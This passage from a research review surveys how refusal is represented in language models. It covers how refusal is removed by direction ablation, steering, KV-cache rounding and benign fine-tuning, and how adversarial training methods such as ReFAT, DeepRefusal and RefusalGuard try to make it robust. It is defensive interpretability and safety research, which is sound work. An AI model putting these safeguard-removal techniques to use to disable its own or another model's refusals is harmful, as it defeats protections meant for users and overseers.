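| Qwen, SFT | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
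| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |
| Qwen, reasoning | Same layers for both | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |

They conclude that steering works consistently better at recognition layers. The ORPO version of Qwen is an exception, because steering at its execution layers reduced harmful answers slightly more and left accuracy intact. The comparison also favours recognition layers by design. According to the paper's formulas, the steering vector is the normalised difference in means, and recognition layers are defined as the layers where this vector is longest. The same steering strength therefore gives a larger push there.

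Steering broke Llama under every training method. At half the maximum steering strength, MMLU accuracy fell from 35.5% to zero with SFT, from 31.5% to 4% with reasoning training, and from 28.5% to zero with ORPO. Scores this far below chance mean the model had stopped giving valid answers.

The ORPO version of Gemma already gave few harmful answers, so Nguyen and colleagues steered it away from refusal instead. Over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. When they steered a single attention head away from refusal, over-refusal rose slightly. They suggest that other components compensate when one changes, which would fit the redundancy seen in patching.

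Small differences in these tables are not reliable. The Qwen model trained with ORPO scored 49.5% or 57.0% on MMLU before any steering, depending only on where the researchers had attached the steering code. Responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Nguyen and colleagues propose three goals for safety training. Refusal should not depend on a few components, steering towards safety should not harm general ability, and small local edits should be able to correct the model's safety behaviour. None of their methods achieved all three, and they call this a trilemma.

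The first and third goals seem to conflict when edits target single components, because if many components can each sustain refusal, changing one won't correct much. But if all those components write along one direction, a single steering vector could still correct the behaviour, as it partly did in Gemma's ORPO model.

The second goal seems to depend more on the model than on the training method. Under all three methods, steering left general ability intact in Gemma and destroyed it in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues also cite longer answers from reasoning and over-refusal from ORPO as costs, but neither is among their three criteria. The trilemma describes these nine models but does not show that a better method is impossible. All nine have 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the study does not cover reinforcement learning or the combination of reasoning with preference tuning.

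### Training recipe or architecture?

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue that single-direction and multi-direction accounts of refusal describe two ends of one spectrum, and that the post-training recipe, not the architecture, determines where a model falls on it.

The evidence comes from rounding the keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens. Systems often round them to save memory. If all coordinates share one rounding scale, the coordinate with the widest range sets the step size. With a range of 100 and 15 steps, each step is about 6.7, so a coordinate that varies by only 2 loses most of its information. Rounding can destroy refusal if refusal depends on coordinates with small ranges. This tests which coordinates carry refusal but doesn't measure how many directions refusal uses.

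*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026), a longer paper by the same researchers, also rounds one layer at a time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, rounding only the first layer turned 68.8% of refusals into compliance. In Yi 1.5 9B, no layer had an effect larger than 23.5%, but 33 of the 48 layers had effects above 10%. Refusal therefore looks concentrated in one layer in Qwen and spread across many in Yi. But some of Qwen's sensitivity may not be specific to refusal, because rounding all its layers at a milder setting also severely damaged its ability to predict ordinary text.

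These results can't separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture. The eleven models come from different developers and differ in both, and Xu and colleagues did not train one base model in two ways. They also note that Qwen and Gemma lose their refusals at very different levels of rounding despite similar training pipelines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the recipe is the deciding factor.

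Nguyen and colleagues ran a better test by varying the training method and the base model separately, and they found that both matter. In Llama, the dominant components changed with the training method. Qwen relied on MLP blocks under every method, and Gemma showed similar patterns under SFT and ORPO. But the base models differ in pretraining data as well as architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two factors.

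### The last data a model saw in pretraining

In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro show that such differences in pretraining data can matter even when they are invisible after SFT. They made six copies of an early OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six copies then went through identical SFT and DPO.

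After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy and by 24.0 points in the safety copy. The gap was largest on the harmful requests in XSTest, where refusal fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. A reinforcement learning stage that taught the models to find greatest common divisors also reduced refusal, by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

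DPO weakened refusal in Lu and colleagues' experiment, while ORPO strengthened it in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The training data probably explains the difference. Lu and colleagues' preference pairs rewarded general helpfulness, while Nguyen and colleagues' pairs contrasted safe and unsafe answers. The effect of preference tuning on refusal therefore depends on what the preferred answers have in common.

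The safety text had little effect unless it came last. When Lu and colleagues trained copies of a model on both safety text and filtered web text, refusal on XSTest fell by 34.8 points if the safety text came second and by 50.7 points if it came first. Exposure to refusal phrases doesn't seem to explain the protection, because a copy trained on discussions of AI values and rules, which contained more of these phrases, gained no consistent benefit. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harmful requests.

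Lu and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, so it is unknown whether the copies already had different refusal directions after SFT or only responded differently to later training. Protection also shrank as the extra text became a smaller share of pretraining, from 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled about 1% of earlier training to 3.0 points at 0.1% and only about 0.5 points at 0.01%. A larger share of specialised data at the end of pretraining could still have a lasting effect. Some of the differences that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to architecture may therefore come from differences in the final pretraining data of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

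## Does adversarial training spread refusal out?

Measurements by Abbas and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal rather than dispersing it. They had expected the opposite because this method trains the model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed, which should favour models that have several ways to produce a refusal instead of depending on a single direction.

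### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step changes the weights θ to lower the loss despite that perturbation:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the part of the network below the perturbation, g is the part above it, yᵢ is the desired answer to prompt xᵢ, and ε limits the perturbation's length. In embedding-space training, f only turns tokens into vectors, while in latent adversarial training it also includes some of the layers. Prompt-based training changes the text itself, so the inner step has to search through possible wordings. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report that one prompt-based method needs 2,566 forward passes per training step,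 compared with 11 for the embedding-space and latent versions.

The limit on the length of perturbations weakens the argument for redundancy. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests averaged 6.4 along the refusal direction r. Suppose the model refuses whenever this reading exceeds 4, and perturbations have a length of at most 3. The worst perturbation lowers the average reading to 3.4, and the model answers. Training could fix this by raising the harmful average to 8, so that the worst perturbation would leave a reading of 5. Refusal would then be more robust but would still use one direction. But ablation sets the reading to zero however large it was, so a model can withstand it only by using something other than r.

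### Embedding-space and latent training in Llama 2 7B

Abbas and colleagues compared the released chat version of Llama 2 7B with two copies they trained further, one with perturbations to its token embeddings and the other with perturbations to the residual stream at the fourth layer (latent training). For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they decomposed the differences between the two activations in each pair. The first two directions accounted for about 54% of the variance in the released model, 49% after embedding-space training and 74% after latent training.

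Most of the increase came from the second direction, whose share of the variance rose from 4.8% to about 20%. The first direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%, so the stable rank barely changed, from 2.0 to about 1.9. The first direction had ten times the second's share in the baseline, but less than three times after latent training. By that comparison, latent training made refusal more two-dimensional, concentrating the variance in a plane rather than along a line.

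The table shows how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after ablation of a single direction, taken from its own activations or another model's.

| Model | Own direction | Baseline's direction | Latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.38% | same as own | 10.77% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.08% | 24.04% | 13.65% |
| Latent training | 16.92% | 25.77% | same as own |

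Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own refusal direction. But the difference from the baseline is only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 4.7 points calculated from the standard errors. The higher figure for embedding-space training is well outside that margin.

Ablating the direction from the latent-trained model removed the most refusal in all three models. It cut refusal in the embedding-space model to 13.65%, so that model still depended largely on one direction, and its own difference in means was a poor estimate of that direction. A model's refusal can therefore appear redundant because the researchers ablated the wrong direction. The baseline's own estimate was also poor, though less so, since the latent-trained model's direction removed more refusal there too. Latent training may have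 made harmful and harmless activations differ more cleanly along a direction that the chat model already used.

Latent training also did not spread refusal across layers. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to compute and ablate the direction in all three models.

Three variants of one model can't establish a general effect of either method. There is only one training run per method, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of requests but not the randomness of training. The baseline also received no extra training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the perturbations from that of further fine-tuning. Separating them would require another copy trained on the same data without perturbations.

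### R2D2, checkpoint by checkpoint

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is a prompt-based method that its developers published with the HarmBench safety benchmark in 2024. It keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial text attached and repeatedly updates some of that text to work against the current model. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, applied it to the base version of Mistral 7B with this loss:

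L = L_clean + 0.5 L_away + 0.5 L_toward

The first term trains the model to imitate helpful answers. The second lowers the probability of harmful answers to the adversarial prompts, and the third raises the probability of a refusal. The target refusal is the same for every prompt, which should favour a single direction, according to Labunets's argument.

Lan and colleagues compared R2D2 with SFT on ordinary conversations. For each method, the reference checkpoint in the table is the earliest one with stable refusals, which is step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT. The attacks were a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones came from XSTest. Three annotators judged the answers to 60 benign requests.

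| Step | R2D2: attacks that succeeded | SFT: attacks that succeeded | R2D2: harmless lookalikes refused | R2D2: benign requests answered at least partly | R2D2: layer of controlling direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 64.0% | 100% | 0% | 24 |
| 50 | 0% | 50.5% | 100% | 0% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | 57.0% | 100% | not reported | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 86.7% | 0 |

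The early checkpoints resisted every attack because they refused everything. By step 500 the model had become fairly useful again, but a quarter of the attacks worked. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks for each checkpoint, the best method never succeeded at step 50 but succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. Much of the later checkpoints' robustness was therefore specific to the old attacks.

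To find the controlling direction, they computed differences in means at several layers and token positions as candidates. They kept the candidates whose ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by no more than a fixed amount, then chose the one that scored best at moving activations between the harmful and harmless groups. Up to step 100, the chosen direction was in a late layer. By step 250 it was in the first layer, and the part of its score that measures movement towards refusal had fallen from about 0.97 to 0.20.

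The SFT model's controlling direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50, and that model was never robust, so the move doesn't explain the robustness. The late layers may also still separate harmful from harmless requests, since Lan and colleagues point out that a late direction can do this but fail the limit on side effects. The earliest checkpoints are harder to interpret because the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike. The difference between them therefore can't represent the decision to refuse, and more probably represents harmfulness.

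### Neither more dimensions nor more rotation

The R2D2 model's effective rank stayed near 1.24 throughout, and the SFT model had almost the same value. In both models, a single direction held at least 95% of the energy. If R2D2 worked by adding dimensions, the effective rank should have been higher when the model was more robust.

The flat numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Lan and colleagues decomposed a matrix with one row for each combination of layer and token position, and each row was an average over prompts. A low effective rank shows that the average shift from harmless to harmful prompts has a similar direction across layers and token positions. It can't show whether different requests use different refusal directions, because averaging removes those differences. Labunets's matrices had one row per prompt, so they could have shown such differences.

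Rotation doesn't explain robustness any better. Between the reference checkpoint and step 500, the largest principal angle between the top three-dimensional subspaces was 42.6° for R2D2 and 53.3° for SFT. The SFT model had rotated further but was much less robust, so more rotation does not always bring more robustness. We can learn little about the main direction from either angle, though, because the other two directions in each subspace together hold less than 5% of the energy, and a small change in the activations could turn them a long way.

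Ablating the controlling direction at step 500 made the model refuse more, although removing a refusal direction should reduce refusal. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from 25.0% to 0.3%, and refusal of harmless lookalikes rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. Ablating a three-dimensional subspace at the same layer raised those refusals to 96.8% and cut the share of benign requests that the model at least partly answered from 86.7% to 38.3%. The same ablations had much smaller effects in the SFT model. R2D2 may have left refusal as the default response, and the first-layer direction may help the model recognise when an ordinary answer is appropriate, but Lan and colleagues did not test this. They conclude only that a small subspace controls refusal and that it cannot be altered without affecting helpfulness.

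Other prompt-based training has produced robust refusal with a clearly one-dimensional component. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired harmful requests with adversarial rewrites that had jailbroken the original model. They trained five reasoning models so that their activations on the rewrite, at the few template tokens just before the answer, matched the original model's activations on the plain request. This loss trains the model to use an existing representation in more situations and doesn't reward it for forming a new one.

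Shah and colleagues averaged the change in activations that this training had caused and used it as a steering vector. Adding enough of it to the original Qwen 3 8B made the model refuse almost all the rewrites, though at the highest strength the model also refused about 21% of benign prompts. Subtracting it from the trained model made that model comply with most of the rewrites. The subtraction is weak evidence by itself, for the same reason as in Raina and colleagues' study of DPO. The addition is more informative because it shows that one direction was enough to reproduce the defence in a model that had never had the training.

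### ReFAT: refusing without the refusal direction

A model trained against bounded perturbations can keep its refusal direction and strengthen it. Yu and colleagues' refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) prevents this by removing the direction during training. It also replaces the compute-intensive inner search for perturbations with a simple calculation.

Every four training steps, ReFAT recomputes the difference in means at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then removes the direction from the activations on harmful requests half of the time and trains the model to refuse either way. For a harmful request x and a harmless request u, the loss is

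L = −p log π(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log π(refusal | x) − log π(helpful answer | u)

with p = 0.5. The text describes the removal as ablation, but the printed formula subtracts the whole difference in means, which moves the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one. Under either version, making the difference larger would not help the model, because the next recalculation would remove the larger difference too.

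Yu and colleagues chose to remove the refusal direction because adversarial prompts have a similar effect. Across four kinds of attack, the average shift in activations pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and restoring the component along that direction made most of the attacks fail. They also argue that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation. To support this, they ranked it against 99 random vectors of the same length. That is an easy test to pass, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any direction that affects refusal.

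With the refusal direction ablated, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests before ReFAT and 10.4% after it. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Training on the same refusals without removing the direction left the rates at 50.8% in Llama, 70.0% in Mistral and 44.2% in Gemma, so removing it during training accounts for most of the drop in Llama and Mistral but only about a third of it in Gemma. Embedding-space training left rates between 36.5% and 67.2%, and R2D2 left rates of about 44% in the two models it could train. After ReFAT, refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell slightly in Llama and rose by half a point in Gemma and four points in Mistral.

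The answers suggest that the new robustness came from refusing after the answer had begun. With the direction ablated, the original Llama model tended to open in a friendly tone and continue with a harmful answer, while the ReFAT model often opened in the same tone and then refused in the next sentence. This resembles the extended refusals in Abu Shairah and colleagues' study. The ReFAT model may have a second mechanism for refusal, or it may use the same kind of mechanism later in the answer. Yu and colleagues did not measure the geometry after training, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

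### DeepRefusal: a moved direction or a spread one?

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. It computes one refusal direction r before training and never updates it. During training, it ablates this direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

h′ = h − QM r(r·h)

Q is drawn once per layer and M once per token. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so at the recommended p = 0.5 the ablation affects about a quarter of layer-token combinations. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to refuse.

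Because the direction stays fixed, training could succeed by moving refusal to a new direction. Xie and colleagues tested this by ablating both the original model's direction and a direction recomputed in the trained model. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers at different values of p, along with its refusals of 200 harmless prompts.

| p | Original direction ablated | Recomputed direction ablated | Harmless prompts refused |
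|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, refusal hardly depended on the old direction, but ablating the new one disabled most of it, so refusal had moved without spreading out. At p = 0.5 and above, ablating either direction alone did not disable most refusal, as one would expect if the model had several ways to produce it, but the model also refused more harmless prompts.

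The result at p = 0.5 did not hold for every model. Ablating the recomputed direction produced no harmful answers in Gemma 7B, but it produced harmful answers 36.9% of the time in Llama 2 7B. Ablating the original direction in Llama 2 7B produced none. Refusal in that model still depended partly on one direction, which was different from the one removed during training.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Llama 3 8B trained this way gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests after its own refusal direction was ablated, far more than the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT. Xie and colleagues found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. If so, removing them during training would do little to teach the model to refuse without them. The two figures also come from different tests. Yu and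 colleagues set the component along the direction to its average on harmless requests, instead of to zero. Their ablation led the original Llama 3 8B to give harmful answers only 53.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% in Xie and colleagues' test.

For the Llama 3 model, Xie and colleagues tried three more directions, including two built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods. None produced more than 1.3% harmful answers. Xie and colleagues did not report stable rank, variance shares or principal angles for any of the models, so their evidence for a distributed representation is that ablations failed. An ablation can also fail because the researchers have not found the right direction, as the embedding-space version of Llama 2 showed.

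### Making the model learn several routes

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) explicitly aimed for redundancy in refusal. In each round, they used gradient descent to find a refusal direction, ablated it along with every direction found earlier, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The next round searched the retrained model. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%.

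That figure alone is weak evidence, because the last round trained the model to refuse under this same ablation. The comparison with a second version is more convincing. That version was trained on the same data for ten rounds, but each round ablated only the latest direction, so the model could go back to using the earlier ones. Ablating all ten of its directions raised harmful answers to 97%, so only the version trained with all its earlier directions ablated learned to refuse without them.

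Only some of the ten directions work as refusal mechanisms. When Coalson and Hong added the directions one at a time, three made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, and two others had a weaker effect. On harmful requests, the model's activations had a positive component along the first five directions but almost none along the last five. Some adversarial prompts reduced the components along the first two by more than half and those along the next three by 25% to 45%, so they never suppressed all five completely. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model a nonlinear form of refusal that no single direction captures.

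They also compared several training methods by ablating new directions in each finished model. Each cell shows harmful answers after ablating only the difference in means, then after ablating only a direction from the gradient search.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 66.5% / 63.5% | 92.0% / 93.0% | 91.0% / 93.0% | 60.0% / 44.0% |
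| Refusals after harmful openings | 1.0% / 6.5% | 2.0% / 16.0% | 1.5% / 4.5% | 42.5% / 22.5% |
| Embedding-space | 0.0% / 3.5% | 0.0% / 13.5% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 25.0% |
| Latent | 7.0% / 3.0% | 51.5% / 23.5% | 56.5% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0% / 2.5% | 16.0% / 37.5% | 0.0% / 22.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% |
| All earlier directions ablated | 1.5% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 17.0% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

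Latent adversarial training left two models vulnerable and made another almost immune, so Abbas and colleagues' result for Llama 2 7B can't hold for every model trained this way. How vulnerable a model appears also depends on which direction is ablated. Llama 3 8B trained with DeepRefusal gave harmful answers 16.0% of the time with one direction ablated and 37.5% with the other, although Xie and colleagues had reported 0.2%. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

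The row for refusals after harmful openings is a useful control because that training does not perturb activations. It shows the model the beginning of a harmful answer and teaches it to recover. Three of the four models resisted ablation about as well after this training as after embedding-space training. Teaching a model to refuse at later tokens may be enough to defeat an ablation based on the prompt, however many dimensions are involved. Some of the resistance also came from broad refusal. After embedding-space training, Llama 3 answered only 18% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It answered 26% after training on harmful openings and 92% after training with all its earlier directions ablated.

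### What the training leaves available

The best explanation of these results is that training produces redundancy only when the model can't lower its loss in a simpler way. A model can resist a perturbation of limited length by strengthening the refusal direction it already has, and the latent-trained Llama 2 model ended up with a direction that was easier to find and more effective to ablate. Under R2D2, refusing everything was enough to defeat the attacks. When training removes one fixed direction, the model can adopt another, as DeepRefusal's did at p = 0.3. Coalson and Hong's method removes each replacement in turn, and it gives the best evidence for several routes to refusal.

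Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, identify a related limitation in latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which both use a single perturbation vector in each training step. Their method learns several vectors at once, chosen to maximise the sum of the singular values of the shifts they cause in a deeper layer. That sum grows when the shifts are long and when they point in different directions, so the model has to refuse under several different perturbations. This may not give refusal more dimensions, because a model could respond to varied perturbations with one strong signal that lies outside all of them.

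The evidence for redundancy and the measurements of dimension come from different models. Abbas et al. and Lan et al. decomposed activations in models that had little or no detectable redundancy. No one has published stable rank or variance shares, computed from a matrix with one row per prompt, for the models that best withstood repeated ablation. These measures might not change much even if the redundancy is real, because a backup route that activates only when the main one fails would add almost nothing to the variance of ordinary activations.

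## What does later fine-tuning on other tasks do to refusal?

Developers often adapt a chat model to a new task by training it on examples that contain neither harmful requests nor refusals. This can still make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models. Of these, 84 answered harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the chat model they came from.

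Most of the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. General instruction-following data weakened refusal the most. Llama 3.1 8B answered 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on 1,600 instruction examples, and at most 1.4% after the same amount of training on school maths or medical questions. In OLMo 2 13B, however, training on maths problems raised the rate by 23 to 35 percentage points. The model's initial responses to the training examples may also matter. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that harmless examples can weaken refusal when the model tends to refuse them before training.

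### Harmfulness stays readable while refusal weakens

Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They read activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, the same two positions Zhao and colleagues had used. At each position, they measured the gap between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores.

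At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97% to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. At the end of the template, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. Harmless requests had stayed where they were, but harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. Differences in means showed the same pattern, with the harmfulness direction keeping its full separation and the refusal direction keeping 43% where refusal had weakened and 88% where it had not.

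Some change at the template's last token is expected, because the model computes the first token of every training answer there. A probe for request length also lost separation at that position, keeping 58% in models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. But the harmfulness probe's separation was much more closely related to refusal. When Cao and colleagues refitted this probe on each fine-tuned model, its separation in models with weakened refusal rose from 38% to 67% of the original. The partial recovery shows that the old direction had become a worse fit, and the remaining loss shows that the representations of harmful and harmless requests had also moved closer together.

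The near-perfect result at the end of the request depends partly on the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% at the template. Cao and colleagues also don't claim that the shift along the refusal direction causes the loss of refusal, and it may only accompany it.

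### Drift, distortion and interference

In May 2026, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, proposed three explanations for the loss. They start from a concept cone in the original model and take a set of k perpendicular unit vectors, B₀, that spans it. Each explanation has its own measure:

- **Drift:** Activations on harmful requests move away from the original refusal subspace. The measure is ‖B₀ᵀh‖/‖h‖, the share of the activation's length that lies in the subspace.
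- **Distortion:** The refusal directions themselves change. Asif and Amiri find a new basis Bₜ after training and compute one minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. They also measure how evenly activations use the k directions, with an entropy that is highest when all shares are equal.
- **Interference:** Learning the task pushes activations along refusal directions. The measure is the share of the length of the change from a training step that lies in the original subspace.

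The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the constraint they propose.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of length in refusal subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Change of subspace | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Evenness (entropy) | 1.384 | 1.252 | 1.372 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Successful attacks | 7% | 41% | 12% |

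A subspace change of 0.31 means an average cosine of 0.69, which corresponds to 46° if all the angles are equal. The entropy fell from the value for almost exactly four equal shares to the value for about 3.5. This drop is modest and depends on which four vectors the researchers choose to describe the subspace.

The first row is a less convincing measure of refusal. A share of 0.91 in length means that a four-dimensional subspace held 83% of the activation's squared length, though the activation has 4,096 dimensions and must also represent the subject and wording of the request. The subspace probably includes a large component common to all prompts. A change in that component could lower the share without affecting refusal, and Asif and Amiri report no comparison with harmless prompts.

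All the measures worsened together during training, so we can't tell from their timing which change weakened refusal. The paper also describes these changes as effects of a deliberate stress test with 10 harmful examples. Cao and colleagues provide better evidence of both drift and a change in the direction itself when the data is harmless.

### Do task updates conflict with safety?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a competing explanation to interference in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They compared random examples with those whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety. All three sets weakened refusal by similar amounts, so conflicting examples are not necessary for the loss. This doesn't rule out interference as Asif and Amiri measure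 it, because gradients that barely conflict in weight space can still shift activations along refusal directions.

Guo and colleagues think that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. They used the model's own output layer to convert the activation at each layer into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. Supplying a refusal-style opening halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing the weights.

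They place the break mainly in the final layers, partly because swapping activations there between the two models most affected whether the model refused or complied. But such swaps tend to have larger effects in late layers in any model, as in Nguyen and colleagues' patching experiments. Cao and colleagues already saw the change by the halfway point in five of their eight models.

### Penalising movement in the refusal subspace

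RefusalGuard builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small edit δ to the activations at chosen layers. It adds a penalty to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ × average of ‖B₀B₀ᵀδ‖²

The penalty applies only to the part of the edit inside the refusal subspace. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), an edit of (3, 4) would have a penalty of 25 and an equally long edit of (4, −3) would have none.

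The most informative test varied only λ. With no penalty, 41% of attacks succeeded and the score for useful tasks was 78.1%. At λ = 0.1, the figures were 12% and 77.2%, and at λ = 0.5 they were 7% and 74.9%. The strongest penalty therefore restored the original attack rate but lowered the usefulness score by about three points. The improvement in the geometric measures is weaker evidence, because the penalty directly discourages edits from moving activations within that subspace.

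Asif and Amiri also trained Llama 3.1 8B on three harmless tasks. The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Training data | Successful attacks: LoRA | Successful attacks: RefusalGuard | Task accuracy: LoRA | Task accuracy: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
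| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

This comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty, since LoRA changes weights and RefusalGuard edits activations. The LoRA results also conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who found almost no loss of refusal when they trained the same model on the same maths and medical datasets. Longer or more aggressive training might explain the difference.

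### Anchoring the refusal direction

An earlier method, described by Yanrui Du, Fan and colleagues in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), constrains a single direction. They trained three chat models for ten passes through a mixture of reasoning problems and general conversations. At intervals, they recomputed the difference in means at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction moved most during the first pass, and the deeper layers changed strongly in all three models. Cao and colleagues saw similar timing in runs that weakened refusal, where half of the separation at the template's last token was gone after 25 of 200 steps.

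Their method, ProCon, records how far each activation in the training answers lies along the original refusal direction r. It then penalises any change:

L = L_task + α Σ |r·h_now − r·h_start|

The sum covers every layer and every answer token. A large α protected refusal better but reduced what the model learned from the task. Yanrui Du and colleagues therefore also tried a strong constraint for the first few passes, followed by ordinary training. Another version added 1,000 safety examples. The table shows the average success rate across six sets of harmful requests, most of them with adversarial wording.

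| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early constraint | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Strong early constraint and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

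These versions learned the reasoning task about as well as models with ordinary fine-tuning did. Constraining every layer worked better than constraining only the last. In Llama 2, a light constraint on the last layer alone left the success rate at 48.3%.

The light constraint barely helped Llama 3, possibly because it acted on the wrong activations. With only harmless training examples, it holds the activations for harmless requests in place, but Cao and colleagues found that the activations for harmful requests are the ones that move. Adding safety examples extends the constraint to harmful requests. These examples also teach refusal directly, and on their own they cut the rate in Llama 2 from 61.2% to 35.3%. Without the same comparison for Llama 3, it isn't clear how much of the fall to 9.2% came from the constraint.

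No published work compares ProCon or RefusalGuard with an equally strong constraint on random directions. Any restriction on how far activations move might preserve some of the model's old behaviour, including refusal.

### The search for a safety-only subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested whether safety has its own subspace of the weights. If it did, developers could remove the harmful part of a fine-tuning update and keep the useful part.

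To find candidates, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version. A singular value decomposition of each resulting matrix gives the output directions that alignment changed most. The top k of these span the candidate subspace, and a matrix Pₖ projects onto it. The researchers then trained the aligned model further, on maths problems or on harmful questions and answers, and split the new weight change Δ into two parts:

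parallel part = PₖΔ, orthogonal part = (I − Pₖ)Δ

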